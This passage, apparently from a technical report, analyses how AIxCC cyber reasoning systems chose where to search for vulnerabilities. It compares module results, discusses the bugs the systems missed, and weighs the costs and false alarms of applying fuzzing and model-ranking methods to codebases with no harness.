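Comparing the modules inside Atlantis avoids some of these problems. On each challenge, Atlantis-Multilang and the module for the project's language had equal model budgets and roughly equal computing power, and both worked on the same code for the same length of time. Kim and colleagues give these results from the organisers' logs:

| Language | Module | PoVs produced | Passed verification | Duplicates | Harnesses with non-duplicate PoVs |
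|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Atlantis-Multilang | 217 | 76 | 1 | 33 |
| C | Atlantis-C | 185 | 18 | 68 | 5 |
| Java | Atlantis-Java | 424 | 15 | 73 | 10 |
| Java | Atlantis-Multilang | 176 | 8 | 9 | 6 |

In C code, Atlantis-Multilang produced 81% of the PoVs that passed, and it succeeded on far more harnesses than Atlantis-C. Atlantis-C ran several fuzzers in parallel, with models supplying seeds and mutations. Atlantis-Multilang also fuzzed, but had agents that picked out suspicious code. The difference in results suggests that choosing targets with models helped.

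However, Atlantis-Multilang had six ways of generating inputs, including dictionaries of useful values, descriptions of file formats, and concolic execution, which calculates what an input must contain to make the program take a different branch. The table counts successes for the whole module, so the agents that judged bug candidates may have contributed most of them or very few.

The duplicates weaken the comparison further. Atlantis-C had 68 of them and Atlantis-Multilang only one, which suggests that Atlantis-C often triggered bugs that the system had already found. Without Atlantis-Multilang, some of those 68 might have counted as new. The modules also shared seeds, so a PoV credited to one may have started as an input from another.

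In Java, the module that started from a list of dangerous operations produced 15 PoVs, and the general module produced eight. This is consistent with such lists suiting Java, but if the two modules were equally good, the first would still produce 15 or more of the 23 PoVs about 10% of the time. Because of the POI failure, neither module did any substantial work on seven of the 23 planted Java bugs.

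The counts are also of PoVs rather than vulnerabilities, so one bug can be counted more than once. Kim and colleagues list 118 PoVs that passed verification, but Team Atlanta's official total was 43. The organisers later marked many of the others as duplicates or rejected them on manual review. The logs are also incomplete because unstable servers cut some of them short. The figures by harness are harder to inflate with repeated PoVs for one bug, and the same two modules lead in those figures.

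### The bugs nobody found

The systems found 54 of the planted vulnerabilities and missed nine. The baseline, plain fuzzing, found 34, including two of the nine that the systems missed. The systems found the other 32, plus 22 that the baseline missed.

Zhang and colleagues blame practical failures for most cases in which systems missed something that fuzzing could find:

- A libavif challenge used a different testing framework from the usual one, and the PDFBox challenges downloaded their own copy of Jazzer, which bypassed the tools the systems had installed.
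- A double-free bug in systemd, a Linux system manager, crashed the program only on the second run of the same input. The organisers ran each input 100 times, but a CRS that ran it once would have thrown away a valid PoV.
- Systems that grouped crashes by function treated the five overflows in shadowsocks-libev as one bug.

In the last two cases, a system could search the right place, trigger the bug and still get no credit, so a better ranking of functions would not have helped.

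Neither the systems nor the baseline found the other seven bugs. Two of these were in curl and involved null pointers, which hold no valid address. One was behind a series of bit operations and the other behind encryption. Their diffs were 940 and 1,252 lines long, short enough for a model to read in full. At least one system found a second planted bug in the longer diff, a buffer overflow that the program reached through a function pointer. That same diff had also given the systems the location of the bug behind encryption. Some systems may have stopped looking after they found the overflow, but the encryption is the more likely obstacle.

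The five Java bugs are harder to judge. In PDFBox's text-extraction harness, one shallow bug kept blocking two deeper ones. Four of the harness's six planted bugs were timeouts, which leave much less evidence than memory errors because the program may stop at any point in a loop. So a system could have triggered two different bugs and discarded one as a repeat.

Poor target selection could have contributed here, because sink lists and FuzzingBrain's Java rubrics could both miss an infinite loop. A model that examined the right loop might have written a file that reached it without triggering the shallow bug. Choosing the right harness would not have been enough, since the baseline fuzzed that harness directly and also failed.

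So prioritisation may have led the systems to miss some of the PDFBox bugs, but there is no sign that it led them to miss the others. The only clear miss caused by a decision about where to look affected individual teams, when FuzzingBrain stopped using the sanitizer required to detect the bug in dav1d.

Settling the PDFBox cases would require a record of what each system considered and rejected. The ranking was at fault if the faulty loop was on a candidate list with a low score, but not if a PoV writer tried the loop and failed. The organisers designed their logging for live monitoring and scoring, and teams chose which records to upload. Zhang and colleagues recommend that future competitions also log intermediate results and decisions. Outsiders have even less information. *AIxCC curl details* (2025), a post on daniel.haxx.se by curl's maintainer, describes the public website about the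 challenges as giving only partial information.

### Runs since the competition

Zhang and colleagues considered an ablation study too expensive to run themselves. They name OSS-CRS, a framework that runs the released systems outside the competition, as one effort towards such a study.

OpenSSF also reports later results of a different kind. Team Atlanta used OSS-CRS to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, including PHP and the boot loader U-Boot. Developers had fixed nine and confirmed eight more. 42-b3yond-6ug used an expanded version of its own system to find 12 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and related components and 10 in other software.

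These finds show that both systems can find bugs that no organiser planted. They don't show which method found the bugs, how much the searches cost or how many bugs the systems missed. The two teams also searched different projects, so comparing 25 with 22 is no better a test of their methods than comparing 43 with 41 was in the final.

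## Whether the methods carry over to open-ended codebases

One reason to expect these methods to work elsewhere is that the final's challenges were ordinary open-source projects apart from the planted bugs. The systems also found bugs in them that nobody had planted. Call graphs and coverage records work the same way whether or not a bug was planted, so anyone with a large C or Java project should be able to run the released systems on it and get similar results.

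That conclusion rests on five premises, which held in most of the competition:

1. A supplied harness marks which code counts.
2. The faulty change is small, and someone has marked it.
3. There is a bug to find.
4. A crash settles cheaply whether a candidate is real.
5. False alarms and money cost little.

### The supplied harness

Reachability filtering and coverage feedback both start from a harness. Without one, the call graph has no entry point and the fuzzer has nothing to run. AIxCC's harnesses also defined what an attacker could do, because a bug counted if a harness could trigger it.

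Many important projects already have harnesses. Chin and colleagues built OSS-CRS around the OSS-Fuzz project format, which covers more than 1,000 projects, so a system that runs in OSS-CRS needs no further adaptation for each one. A project outside OSS-Fuzz needs a harness first, and Chin and colleagues treat writing it as beyond the framework's scope.

Maintainers' responses after the final showed that the harness is less reliable as a definition of the attacker. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF) had engineers at the security company Ada Logics reproduce the suspected real bugs before anyone reported them. Woeste says in *Hack to the Future*, an account for OpenSSF, that they reproduced all 27, but that some did not count as security problems under the affected project's threat model, which sets out the attacks and failures that the project tries to prevent. Apache POI's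 threat model tells users to "expect any type of Exception when processing documents", so a crash that consists of an exception is not a vulnerability in POI, even if a harness can trigger it. Woeste does not say how many of the 27 were ruled out by threat models.

The organisers had used a different standard. One of the POI bugs in AIxCC's *Arch Assembly Full* is an endless read in the code that parses `winmail.dat` attachments. The quoted sentence covers exceptions, so POI's maintainers might still accept a bug that makes the program run forever. But most of the unplanted Java bugs in the final exhausted memory or overflowed the stack. Java throws an error in both cases, which is close to what POI's maintainers tell users to expect.

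Other maintainers do fix such bugs. FuzzingBrain's *Impact at a Glance* describes three memory-exhaustion flaws in the Java version of Apache Avro, a library for storing and exchanging data, and Avro's developers merged fixes for all three. A harness for either library would report the crash the same way, so a CRS needs some other source of information to predict whether the maintainers will fix the bug.

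A written trust model can help narrow down which functions to search. SRLabs' *decide what to fuzz* uses the example of Mbed TLS, a cryptography library that exposes about 265 public functions in the build it used. Many of them only set options or generate keys and never handle an attacker's data. SRLabs recommends first listing the untrusted sources of input, then ranking the functions against that list. If the list omits a source, whatever depends on that source drops out of the search, just as code can be missed when a call graph lacks a call.

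### Challenges without a harness

AIxCC tried challenges without harnesses on five projects. Zhang and colleagues list them as FreeRTOS-Kernel, an operating system kernel for small devices; lwIP, a compact networking library; OpenSSL, a cryptography library; and the Java projects JT808 and SMS4J. Under the rules for the final (AIxCC, 2025), these challenges were voluntary and earned no points. The organisers provided no separate budget for them and promised never to run them alongside scored challenges. Teams could submit anything they produced through a separate channel, which also accepted new harnesses for the scored projects.

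Teams preparing for the final had little reason to spend engineering time on this. Zhang and colleagues leave the five challenges out of their results and list harness generation as a subject for future competitions. These challenges therefore provide almost no evidence about how the finalists would choose code without a harness.

The organisers also built their own harness generator, SHERPA, and Carney announced its release along with the winners. AIxCC describes it as generating harnesses for attacker-controlled entry points. *HarnessAgent* (2025), a later system, grew out of a study of SHERPA and two other model-based generators on 29 large C projects. The paper warns that models invent code and overlook context, which makes their harnesses less reliable. The study concentrated on internal functions, which are harder to target than the entry points SHERPA was meant for. They often expect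 data that other code has already prepared, so the generator has to reproduce that preparation.

The most useful figures on harness generation come from the FuzzingBrain team's later work, *Two-Week Numbers*. In two weeks, the team generated, checked and fuzzed 472 harnesses for the browser Chromium and its dependencies, 58 libraries in all. It reported 30 findings to the libraries' developers, who had confirmed or fixed 16, rejected three as false positives and not yet answered on 11. The 16 confirmed or fixed findings amount to about one for every 30 harnesses.

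Computing time is a small part of the cost of such a fuzzing campaign. At seven cents per core-hour, six hours on 16 cores costs about $6.70, so fuzzing a harness for each of Mbed TLS's 265 public functions would cost about $1,800. A company could afford to skip ranking the functions, but it would then have to check 265 harnesses for mistakes and sort out the crashes caused by the faulty ones.

FuzzingBrain's *Audit at a Glance* lists four checks that a harness must pass before the team accepts it. The harness must contain no bugs of its own and must call the library correctly. It should preferably use public functions, so that someone outside the library can reproduce a crash, and it must target code that a real attacker could reach. In the last two checks, the team applies a threat model to the choice of harness, which AIxCC's teams never had to do.

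Existing harnesses need checking too. The team audited 586 harnesses already running on OSS-Fuzz and proposed 53 fixes. The audit also found a 25-year-old out-of-bounds read in OpenSSL.

OpenSSL was also one of the final's scored challenges, with 30 harnesses and no planted bug. AIxCC's *openssl_analysis_raw* records that no team scored on it. If the faulty code was in the organisers' copy, as its age suggests, seven systems missed it. They may have had no harness that could reach it, in which case no method of choosing functions would have helped.

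### A small, marked change

Delta mode resembles a common situation in software development, in which a developer submits a proposed change as a diff. Chin and colleagues designed OSS-CRS to accept a diff so that a project could check each proposed change automatically. The diff methods, including FuzzingBrain's delta prompts and the directed fuzzer Bullseye, need a diff as input, which any project with a version history can supply.

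Faulty diffs are rarer in an ordinary version history than they were in the competition. If a project accepts 2,000 changes a year and ten of them introduce a vulnerability, spending $50 on each change would cost $100,000 a year, or $10,000 per bug if the system found all ten. If an agent first read each diff for $0.50 and passed one in ten to the full search, the total would fall to $11,000, but the system would miss any bug that the agent dismissed.

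Searching only changes also leaves existing code unsearched. A search of this week's diff won't find a 25-year-old bug in OpenSSL unless the change happens to expose it. To cover old code, a project needs at least one search like those in full mode, where the finalists did worse on the bugs that plain fuzzing missed.

Chin and colleagues suggest that a development pipeline could submit a diff and receive either a PoV or confirmation that there are no bugs. A CRS can deliver only the PoV, because its result is the same whether it missed a bug or the change was harmless.

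### A bug to find

FuzzingBrain's delta prompt and XPatch strategy relied on the assumption that a bug was present. Ranking candidates and keeping a fixed share of them relies on a weaker form of that assumption.

The assumption is often reasonable for a whole project. Chin and colleagues ran Atlantis on eight OSS-Fuzz projects without planted bugs and found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity. The projects ranged from 3,000 to 1.96 million lines of code. Some had joined OSS-Fuzz recently, and others had been heavily fuzzed for years.

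Atlantis originally needed more than 20 cloud machines in a competition environment that no longer exists. OSS-CRS runs each system in containers on a single computer, with limits on processor cores, memory and model spending. Systems can exchange seeds, PoVs, patches and bug candidates through shared folders. To make Atlantis run outside the competition, the team converted its three bug-finding modules in a total of about eight working days, without changing their main search methods.

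Each project got 24 hours on 16 cores and at most $50 of model use. The eight runs could therefore have cost up to $400 for models and, at seven cents per core-hour, about $215 for computing. That is at most about $62 for each of the ten bugs found. Team Atlanta spent about $2,400 per vulnerability in the final, but that included patching and many machines that worked on other tasks. At the time of writing, maintainers had fixed three of the ten bugs and confirmed a fourth. Counting only those four, the maximum is about $154 each.

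The experiment shows that Atlantis can find bugs without a planted target, but it gives much less evidence about how Atlantis chose where to look. The ported version of Atlantis-C no longer had the scheduler that moved machines between harnesses, and OSS-CRS gives each system the name of a harness to work on. Chin and colleagues also added a plain libFuzzer system to the framework as a baseline but report no results for it on the same eight projects, so it's possible that plain fuzzing would have found most of the ten bugs.

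Woeste reports that FuzzingBrain has found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects since the competition, of which maintainers have confirmed 43 and patched 36. The team chose the projects partly by how widely people use the software and how exposed it is to attack, so they are not a random sample.

None of these counts includes the money spent searching code that yielded no vulnerabilities. A CRS built on the assumption that a bug exists has no reason to stop searching, so outside the competition it needs an external limit, such as the $50 and 24 hours in OSS-CRS. A project could set its own limit based on how much finding a vulnerability of a given severity is worth and how likely another day of searching is to find one.

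Future comparisons may keep the competition's assumption that the code contains bugs. The CRSBench test set, which Chin and colleagues presented in 2026, draws on AIxCC challenges and Team Atlanta's own benchmarks. It can show which system finds more known bugs, but a developer also needs to know how a system behaves on code without bugs.

### A crash that settles the matter

The crash test caught the finalists' wrong guesses before they became PoVs. Outside the competition, developers can run the same check with as little effort on any C project they can build with sanitizers.

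The check is weaker when a model has written the harness. In the invented image library, a generated harness can call `expand_lzw` directly with a width of 65,535. `read_header` would have rejected that width under its original limit of 4,096. AddressSanitizer will correctly report an overflow, but no image file could cause it.

A system can look for such cases by reading the code that calls the function. *FalseCrashReducer* (2025) uses agents for this. On 1,500 functions from OSS-Fuzz, its strategies reduced spurious crashes by up to 8% and cut reported crashes by more than half. Removing half may not be enough if most of the reported crashes are spurious. If 90 of 100 crashes are spurious and the system removes 50 of those, 40 of the remaining 50 are false.

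FuzzingBrain's two-week campaign needed a similar filter. Of its 82 findings, the team reported 30 and dropped 52 because they were flaky, duplicates, faults in the harness or blocked for some other reason. Maintainers had ruled on 19 of the reports and accepted 16.

Many vulnerabilities don't cause a crash. For example, a web application that lets one user read another user's files still runs normally. A missing permission check is harder to detect automatically than the command injection that Jazzer looks for, because who should have access depends on what the application is for.

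### The price of mistakes and of searching

In the final, a few wrong submissions barely lowered a team's score. Outside the competition, a person has to read every report. If ten of a system's 100 reports are false and each false one takes an hour to reject, volunteer developers lose ten hours.

Chin and colleagues write that curl ended its bug bounty after AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers with unconfirmed findings. The developers of the video software FFmpeg criticised Google for reporting bugs without patches, even though the bugs were valid.

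Patching without a PoV, as XPatch, RoboDuck and Lacrosse did, depends most on mistakes carrying a small penalty. Human reviewers could judge such patches instead of the scoring formula, but reviewing a wrong patch that looks plausible may take longer than fixing the bug.

The first-pass scans depend on mistakes being easy to handle only if someone sends their output straight to developers without first requiring a PoV. Woeste suggests that a CRS also compare its findings with the project's documentation before reporting them. That could have removed the POI exceptions. Checking for known bugs would also help, since OSS-Fuzz had already found one of the 27 issues.

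Some other projects had fixed their bugs before the reports arrived. Woeste thinks this is probably because the AIxCC teams had already given those projects the new harnesses, which found the same bugs again. If so, ordinary fuzzing was enough to find the bugs once a suitable harness existed, and the harness mattered more than any choice among the functions it reached.

Zhang and colleagues note that the finalists had hundreds of dollars per challenge, while an individual developer needs something that runs on one machine at minimal cost. The $50 runs of OSS-CRS come closer to that, but most volunteers still wouldn't run 16 cores for 24 hours for every release.

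### How OpenAnt chooses code without a harness

*OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) describes an open-source system for codebases with no harness, diff or planted bug. The system keeps the reachability filter but starts the call graph from functions that receive outside input, such as web request handlers or code that reads files. It recognises these functions by framework conventions, markers in the source and typical parameter names. Then it follows their calls breadth-first, as FuzzingBrain did from a harness.

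The system groups each remaining function with the functions it calls, up to three levels deep by default, which gives the model some of the context that single-function scans lacked. An agent sorts these groups by exposure to an attacker, and a stronger model looks for vulnerabilities in the exposed ones. A further step tries to work out an attack, and the system then writes a test and runs it in an isolated container.

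Korda and Evron ran it on eight projects. The table shows how many items were left after each stage, in total and for OpenSSL.

| Stage | All eight projects | OpenSSL |
|---|---|---|
| Functions in the code | 64,132 | 15,232 |
| Reachable from outside input | 2,281 | 390 |
| Exposed, in the agent's judgement | 586 | 49 |
| Flagged as possibly vulnerable | 376 | 28 |
| Left after the simulated attack | 190 | 3 |
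| Reproduced by a generated test | 144 | 1 |

The whole evaluation cost $1,461, or about $10 for each reproduced finding, but the single OpenSSL finding cost $443. Of the 190 findings that survived the simulated attack, 147 were in Flowise and n8n, two platforms for automating workflows. The method appears to suit web applications, where frameworks label the entry points, much better than it suits a mature C library.

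The 97% cut in OpenSSL may have removed real bugs as well. OpenAnt builds its C call graph from the source text, and Korda and Evron describe no analysis of function pointers. In the image library, function pointers hid the GIF decoder from the strict call graph. Korda and Evron did not measure how many known vulnerabilities the filter keeps. They avoided standard benchmarks because models may have seen the answers in training. That is a fair concern when testing a model's judgement, but a call graph isn't trained, so they could have tested the filter alone on old bugs, as Team Atlanta did.

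OpenAnt uses a generated test instead of a crash to confirm a vulnerability, so it can cover flaws that AIxCC could not score. Missing authorisation was the most common of these among the 190 findings. But a model writes both the test and the environment the test attacks, so the same mistaken assumption can end up in both. A fixed harness and sanitizer make this less likely. The simulated attacker also has only a web browser and no special access. This threat model is clear for Flowise but odd for OpenSSL, whose users are mostly other programs.

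Other recent systems also begin by dividing up the attack surface. Anthropic's published example pipeline compiles the target with AddressSanitizer and then splits the attack surface into parts, according to *defending-code-reference-harness*, a third-party summary by SourcePulse. The "harness" in the pipeline's name is the software around a model, not a fuzz harness. Cloudflare, an internet company, built its own pipeline after trying frontier models on an enterprise codebase. In *Build your own vulnerability harness*, Jones, Godoi and Bourzikas argue against tying such a pipeline to one model, which may be withdrawn or overtaken.

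### Whether better models make filtering unnecessary

Running a small model over the code once was already cheap in 2025, so filtering saves much money only when an agent investigates each item. Whether the methods carry over to open-ended codebases therefore depends mainly on what agents cost.

OpenAnt's agent cost about $0.47 per reachable function, close to the $0.50 that Theori reported for RoboDuck. Korda and Evron estimate that the evaluation would have cost about $23,700 without the reachability filter. They put the saving at more than 96%, but the saving calculated from their totals is about 94%.

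If agents became ten times cheaper, the unfiltered search would cost about $300 per project ($2,370 in total) and the filtered search about $18. Many companies would pay $300 to avoid missing a bug in an important product. A company with 1,000 repositories would pay $300,000 without the filter or $18,000 with it, and would probably keep the filter.

Assigning one agent to each file, rather than each function, also reduces the number of agents, and an agent could still open other files when it needed them. At 500 lines per file, the full-mode projects have about 16,800 files, compared with 334,000 functions. At $0.50 per file, the price of checking one specific suspicion, the total would be $8,400, well within the final's model budget. An open-ended search of a file may cost more. At $5 per file, the total would be $84,000, and the system would again have to decide which files to search first.

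Cheaper models don't reduce the work of dealing with false alarms. Without its filter, OpenAnt would examine 28 times as many functions. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of them, false alarms would rise from about 23 to about 640. A stronger model could lower that rate, and could also recognise an unreachable function by reading its callers. This would cost more than using a call graph, but might lead to fewer mistakes involving function pointers.

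OpenAnt used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which finalists had already used in 2025, so its results can't show how much a stronger model helps. Zhang and colleagues point to the striking bug-finding performance of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. They expect stronger models to allow simpler systems but to keep inventing findings and giving inconsistent answers, so they see a use for conventional analysis alongside the models.

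As agents become cheaper, it makes sense to use reachability to order the search rather than to discard code. The system would start with functions that are reachable in the call graph, then search the rest until the budget runs out. When the graph is correct, this finds the same bugs as a strict filter at about the same time. It also gives the system a chance to find bugs in functions that a strict filter would discard because the graph is missing a call.

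### How far each method carries over

The ratings below concern the choice of where to search. They are cautious because the later bug counts are for whole systems, so they don't show how much each method contributed.

| Method | Premise it needs | Support for using it elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the budget by harness | Supplied harnesses | Moderate for OSS-Fuzz projects, where a fixed limit per run has worked. Nobody has compared ways of dividing it. |
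| Call-graph filtering | A harness, or another list of entry points | Moderate. OpenAnt replaced the harness and cut costs, but the number of bugs it lost is unknown. |
| Searching only a diff | A small, marked change | Plausible for reviewing new code. The later bug counts don't show how many finds came from diffs. |
| Telling the model that a bug exists | A bug to find | Poor. Most ordinary changes are harmless. |
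| Static analysers and single-pass scans | A cheap test for each candidate | Moderate where a sanitizer can confirm the bug, and weak where a person must check the list. |
| Lists of Java sinks | A detector for each kind of attack | Moderate. The dangerous methods are the same in other Java projects, but many flaws involve none of them. |
| Ranking candidates with a model | A cheap test, and tolerance for missed bugs | Moderate. OpenAnt's staged judgements are similar, but they too lack a measure of missed bugs. |
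| Coverage feedback | A sound harness | Good for projects with harnesses. Generated harnesses extend it, at the cost of more false crashes. |
| Directed fuzzing | A harness and a target | Weak. No later result isolates its effect. |
| Patching without a PoV | Cheap mistakes | Poor. Maintainers would have to check every patch. |
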